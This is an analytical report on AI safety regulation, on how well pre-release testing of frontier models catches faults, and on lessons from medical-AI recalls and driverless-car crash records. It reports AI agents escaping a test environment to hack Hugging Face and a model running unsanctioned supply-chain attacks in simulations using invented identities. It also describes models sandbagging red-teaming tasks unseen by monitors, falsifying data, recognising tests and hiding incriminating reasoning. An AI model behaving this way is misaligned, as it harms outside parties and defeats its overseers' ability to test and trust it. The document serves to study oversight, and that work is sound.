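The omission was awkward because it came soon after agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, but in August the company asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

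Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation that month. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, and his staff were also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which Bonta could have used without SB 53. In it, he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California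 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. That could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares that maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. In proportion, it is like a one-dollar fine for someone with $730,000.

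### What the laws added

CSIS concluded that the laws that passed mirror industry practice, and the history of safety frameworks supports this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Anthropic later wrote a proposal for legislators, with the explicit aim of influencing these bills, and endorsed California's SB 53. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the existence of safety frameworks can't be credited to that law.

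The frameworks' contents may owe more to legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. OpenAI's new document lists harmful manipulation, which European law covers but California's does not, and OpenAI says the document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. So the laws probably widened what some companies promised to assess, but the missing tiers suggest that a wider promise doesn't always lead to a published assessment.

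The index also allows a rough comparison of company practice before and after SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and weights of their own choosing. The institute then averaged their grades.

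| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Of the five American developers, one improved after SB 53 took effect, two declined and two kept the same grade. The three Chinese companies did slightly worse. Eight companies are far too few to show an effect in either direction. The institute also changed the measure between editions, adding indicators for military use and the handling of major safety incidents, so a company could lose marks for a defence contract while its testing improved. Some indicators have little to do with any legal duty, such as whether a company endorsed a public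 statement on superintelligence or answered the institute's own survey.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures only how much a developer tells the public about its data, computing power, models and users. It gives one point for each of 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some indicators and added several secretive companies. The 2025 edition appeared in December, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline. But it suggests that companies can become less open when they can choose how much to publish.

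The best argument for a law that copies existing practice is that companies can drop a voluntary practice, and a legal duty might preserve it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a dangerous limit. If such retreats are normal, SB 53 should be compared with a future in which companies' frameworks get weaker, and keeping them at their current strength would be an achievement.

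Anthropic dropped the pledge from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. According to Gallagher, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law, defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. SB 53 did not keep the pledge in place because it holds a company to the document it writes for the law, and the company decides which promises to include in that document.

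A law of this kind could even discourage promises. A broken commitment can now bring a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep ambitious ones out of the legal document. There is no evidence that this is why Anthropic dropped its pledge. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company dropped it because it couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Six months later OpenAI, by then subject to SB 53, also released a programming model and argued that the safeguard in question did not apply. The law did not stop the release,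 but it gave OpenAI's critics a statute to cite and a public official to complain to.

### Recognising paper compliance

A company can satisfy the wording of a rule without reducing the danger. One of the first questions to ask about a rule is therefore who decides whether it applies. In New York the employer decides, and in California a company can face a similar choice with each release, because it has to decide whether an update amounts to a new model. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to carry out a new evaluation after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about one, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that Google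 had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may have tested it thoroughly, but during that week outsiders had only the company's statements to rely on.

The wording of a framework matters just as much. Critics could show that xAI had breached its framework because it specified a test and a number. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty into account", nobody could have shown a breach. A clean record under SB 53 may therefore mean only that the company promised nothing definite. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

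Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53's lack of prescribed standards, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good ones. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the standards, but says it doesn't follow that companies should. American companies can't write their own accounting rules. A private board of specialists writes them, supervised by a federal regulator, but no comparable body exists for AI.

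Self-assessment can distort results without anyone lying. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model was dangerous could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But tests of new abilities are often inconclusive, and staff under that pressure then have a strong reason to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

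Outside auditors, which Illinois will require, reduce this pressure only if they have demanding standards to check against and can publish the results. Gallagher expects that an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its compliance framework would probably pass it, because the framework commits the company to so little. New York's auditors were also independent, but employers controlled whether anyone saw their reports.

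Finally, enforcement depends on someone checking whether companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In the first year, much as the paper predicted, a small nonprofit found the alleged violations by reading what OpenAI had published.

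*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more hopeful. It applies the approach of Bommasani and colleagues to SB 53, and presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later ones. (One author has since joined Anthropic, and Ball was on the report's advisory group.) But California has so far done more to trust companies than to verify what they do. In November 2026 the report still treated basic matters as choices for the state to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

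A regulator that investigates a company may still learn very little. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. To judge how well an agency enforces such a rule, it would help to know how many companies it has checked without waiting for a complaint, and whether it saw anything they had not already published.

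## Whether safety tests find dangerous faults before release

A company that fully complies with a testing rule still learns only what its tests can detect, and its own staff design most of those tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the safety report released with it, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes OpenAI's testing choices in detail.

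### From a danger to a decision

Safety testing starts with a list of dangers. OpenAI assessed whether Astra could help with biological and chemical weapons or hacking, and whether it could speed up AI research itself. Its staff worked out who might attempt each kind of harm and where those people would get stuck without help. They held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to prepare for the most serious biological cases. No one will write a test for a route to harm that the people planning the tests haven't thought of.

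Testers can't ask a model to help build a weapon and wait to see whether it works, so they use substitute tasks. One of Astra's biological tests used SHP2, a well-studied human protein that is not a threat. The company Velocity Bio had measured how 411 small mutations change how the protein works but had not published the results, so the model could not have memorised them. Testers showed Astra about half of the measurements and asked it to predict the rest. This is a much narrower problem than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the more dangerous work either. A high score would be harder to interpret, because making a weapon takes much more than predicting how a protein behaves.

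A stand-in test can also reveal its answer to the model. In an older test, models had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out that exactly one would, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". The company has retired that test.

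The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, which can lower its test score even when it knows the answers. Astra scored 48% on a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, but 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed some guardrails, and give it software tools and plenty of time.

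Safety tests may underestimate what users later achieve with a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared basic versions of leading models with versions that outside programmers had equipped with better supporting software. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate on a programming test by almost 40%, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

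Testers then compare the score with a threshold. On the SHP2 test, a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting it was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30. The 0.60 threshold does not correspond to any biological change, and Astra's score would have counted as a warning if OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.40.

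The top rating for hacking, "Critical", depends on a written description instead of a number. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used browser on its own. It broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

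OpenAI concluded that Astra met the description. To its credit, when in doubt it ruled against its own product, despite the kind of pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Even with that rating, though, the company could release the model if it judged the safeguards sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided.

OpenAI paused Astra about a month before the launch because the model triggered the company's safety protocols, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. The finding led to a delay and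 more safeguards, but how much harm it prevents depends on whether those safeguards work.

### What government testers have found

Government testers have spent much of their effort on whether safety tests find dangerous faults before release. The main testing bodies are UK AISI and a small centre in the US Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic have given both bodies access voluntarily.

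By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models. It reports finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets round the protections for many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards it tested. But these techniques are becoming harder to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and protection still varies between companies.

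OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of what a company changed in response to government testing. From May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules on users or to further training of the software that screens conversations.

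CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked, and found the flaws only when it attacked the released version. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two bodies found weaknesses before and after release. One attack led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing one flaw. In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), reports that the institute's biosecurity work with the two companies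 found dozens of vulnerabilities.

This is the best evidence that outside testing leads to repairs, but it comes from the participants, and a company has little reason to publicise a finding it ignored. Counting repairs also overstates the harm avoided, because ordinary attackers might never have found some of the flaws. UK AISI's testers could see details of the safeguards and read the monitoring software's reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off the system that would have banned them. But OpenAI says CAISI's attack took real innovation, so the company's own staff might well have missed it.

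OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with testers can reveal more than a single evaluation before launch. If that is right, a law requiring one test before release would mandate the less useful kind of testing.

In 2026 UK AISI found a fault in a model's own behaviour. It gave the model, Astra, difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked simulated outside targets. In some runs it invented identities and made honest contributions to an open-source project so that the developers would trust it enough to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went beyond the exercise in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Customers would want to know that clearer instructions help this much, though many will still write vague ones.

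UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days after the launch, reports that Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had been better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct, because the institute built its exercise around recent real incidents and switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. The attack rate is also uncertain. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives a figure more than double the one OpenAI published, perhaps because the scenarios or the counting method differed. A rule that requires "a test" of this danger lets whoever runs it choose the scenarios, the counting method and whether to leave the classifiers on.

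### How much a clean result rules out

Before release, UK AISI also checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research unprompted, and found no instances. Two months after the launch, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. The institute may have been looking for more blatant sabotage, but it would have been wrong to conclude from its result that Astra could be trusted with safety research.

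Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare fault. If a model fails with probability p on each use, it gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^3000. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean result leaves reasonably possible, known as the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 1 in 1,000

If a model completes 3,000 trials that resemble real use without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures daily. For other large tests with no failures, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

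| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 | 150 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

One of Astra's tests matches the third row. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran 20,000 trials in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra never falsified data. The test was large by the field's standards, but its result does not rule out 150 failures a day.

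OpenAI ran a larger test by replaying 54,218 real tasks from its own programmers in a simulated setting. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 runs of the model Astra (0.063%) and 73 of Sol. Astra's rate would produce about 630 flags a day across a million such tasks. A sample of only 3,000 tasks would have had roughly a 15% chance of producing no flags and so missing Astra's misbehaviour.

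These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. A tester learns much less from 3,000 rewordings of ten questions than from 3,000 different questions. The calculations also assume that failures occur by chance, whereas an attacker looks for one and then repeats it. For deliberate misuse, the time an expert needs to break the safeguards is a better measure than a failure rate.

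### Models that recognise a test

A test resembles real use even less if the model can tell that it is being tested. Developers look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

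Astra behaved well in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them. If a model showed no faults in 3,000 trials, but behaved well in half of them only because it recognised the test, the other 1,500 would be the only ones that counted as evidence. The upper bound on its fault rate would then double from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

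To check how much recognising a test affected the models' behaviour in its replayed tasks, OpenAI left out every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is decent evidence that the improvement is not just a result of Astra recognising tests. But this check misses cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the website LessWrong, goes further and treats some of the seemingly better behaviour as a warning sign.

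A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered that UK AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked outsiders only when it correctly believed that they didn't exist, the 60 bad runs would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute was still investigating this when Astra was released. It had reason not to dismiss the result, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they did things they weren't allowed to do.

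From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software deliberately designed to detect official emissions tests. It used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

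Volkswagen's cars passed a compulsory emissions test, so a regulator who judged the rule by its pass rate would have thought it a success. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments, drove them on ordinary roads and found that they polluted more than they had in the test. Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written software to behave differently during testing, but an AI developer could produce a similar effect by accident, because much of a model's training takes place in settings that resemble tests. The remedy is probably also to test under conditions of ordinary use, and OpenAI's replay of real tasks is a step towards that. A law that fixes one published test procedure makes the problem worse, because a developer can train a model to pass it.

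### Scores and real harm

Test scores can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology experiment. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. But laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a written test can't measure, so the result would be alarming only if terrorists mainly lacked good instructions.

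In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and co-authors randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. The tasks modelled the main steps of a procedure for producing a virus. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

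The trial is a useful correction to the written tests, but its percentages represent only about four people finishing in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models also dated from mid-2025 and were much weaker than Astra. The researchers ran the trial that summer and published it the following February, after developers had released newer models. Requiring such a trial before every release would give better evidence than a written test, but would delay each model by months.

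Scores on hacking tests are a similarly imperfect measure of the harm a model could do. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI cautioned that its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might have stopped the attack. The simulations also quickly become too easy. By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest simulation, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. Once several models beat a test, it no longer shows which of them is the most dangerous.

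### Accidents, delays and who gets to test

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a routine hacking evaluation with real internet access and without misuse filters, since an attacker would have the same tools. It later reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 of the runs (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test environment that month, and Anthropic reported three cases of its own on 30 July.

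UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Its test of Astra avoided the danger by simulating everything, but a model may recognise a simulation more easily, so testers have to choose between a safer test and a more convincing one.

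Delay is the drawback that companies feel most. Astra's pause lasted about a month, and in late September OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1, over security worries, according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Delay also affects defenders who want to use these models to find flaws in their own systems. During its tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers. Defenders have to wait for a model's release to do similar work. Attackers have to wait too, and it is unclear which side gains more from a month's delay.

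In the most abrupt interruption, the government's export-control directive of 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. The episode showed that a government can stop a frontier model. But the government's hacking tests are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the models it stopped were more dangerous than those it let through.

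In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Earlier that month Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

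The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, companies launched at least three models that the institute had apparently not tested, in the same month that it published its findings on Astra. Because access was voluntary, the institute could not require companies to let it test their models.

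The American centre has much less capacity to fill such a gap. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. It has also stopped publishing its results.

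Officials at the centre now report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The administration might also press for findings that justify its decision to force two models off the market. Supporters of the move say that officials closer to the president may get more attention and money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

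## What happened with medical AI and driverless cars

Laws on frontier models are too new to have a measured effect on injuries, but medical AI and driverless cars have been subject to compulsory safety rules for longer. Manufacturers need the US government's permission to sell most medical AI, and operators of driverless cars must report their crashes. Both products sometimes injure people, and outsiders can count the official records on each.

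### Medical AI and its recalls

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan could qualify if it does much the same job as an older program about as well. Many manufacturers test their software on stored images from past patients. The route does not require a prospective trial, in which doctors use the device on new patients and researchers record what happens.

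*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may itself have qualified by resembling a still older one, so a gap in the evidence can pass down a chain of products. A device with no predecessor goes through the De Novo route, where its manufacturer must show independently that it is safe and effective. A company therefore has less to prove if it can find a similar device already on the market.

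*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) checked 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. (A recall can mean correcting a device, often with new software, or removing it.) The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

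Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive why the trials were missing: "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it."

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a reported clinical study for 505 of 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of this difference may come from the type of device. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone, perhaps because equipment can also overheat or break. In the adjusted model, a typical device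 had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the data were compatible with no difference.

The model may also have adjusted for too much, because it included problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale, such as software faults. If a missing trial leads to a recall because nobody caught a software fault in time, adjusting for the fault removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The true link probably lies between the two studies' estimates, but neither study's design can establish that missing trials caused recalls.

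Recalls don't measure harm to patients either, since they depend, like incident reports, on how hard companies look for faults. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may have pressed those companies to launch early. Larger companies may also have more customers, and so more chances to hear about a fault. The study left out software updates that the manufacturer didn't call a recall, so it could have missed many repairs.

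Every device in both studies had gone through FDA review, so neither study shows whether requiring clearance prevents injuries. They do help identify what the existing rule may be missing. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective evaluation or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would let patients use a helpful device sooner, but would also expose them to risk while the data were being collected. This approach would work only if the FDA were willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had already bought.

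### Crash reports, permits and Cruise

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order that requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021), the order covers both cars that drive themselves and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a person's supervision. The order does not require anyone to get approval before putting a car on the road.

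At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage for reporting. It kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some duties, according to the law firm Sidley in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The higher threshold makes the reports easier to compare with police records of crashes involving human drivers, but it excludes some minor events that might have given early warning of a fault.

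Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes. Companies also need separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The Public Utilities Commission authorises companies to carry paying passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit or restrict where a company's cars may go.

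On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, and that they learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

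On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Two days later the company halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the next month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

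The two federal penalties came to about 0.02% of that investment. The suspension cost Cruise far more, because the company couldn't operate in San Francisco without a permit. For a company in that position, a regulator's power to stop the product is probably a better deterrent than a fine of this size. But that power did not deter Cruise from filing an incomplete report. Crash-reporting rules rely on operators to report their own failures honestly, and the regulators would have had a harder time if the car had not recorded video.

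### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the best-documented safety record of any driverless car company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They judged this at least possible for 159 of the 736 (22%). Simply counting the original reports would have given a figure more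 than ten times as high.

Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles of driving with no human behind the wheel. That rate was 68% lower than human drivers' in the same urban areas, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo has since published its own comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

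| Injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Waymo's own figures, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.28 against 1.49 for humans (81% lower) | 0.67 against 3.77 for humans (82% lower) |
| Phoenix | 0.25 against 1.33 (81% lower) | 0.56 against 1.95 (71% lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.31 against 1.27 (76% lower) | 0.67 against 6.71 (90% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 against 1.73 (77% lower) | 0.86 against 2.49 (65% lower) |
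| Austin | 0 against 1.42 (few miles) | 0.52 against 3.25 (84% lower) |

The human rates differ so much because the two studies calculate them differently. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to account for them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, which is still large. The two overall results agree, which is reassuring because Waymo had a commercial interest in its answer and the insurers' researchers used a different method.

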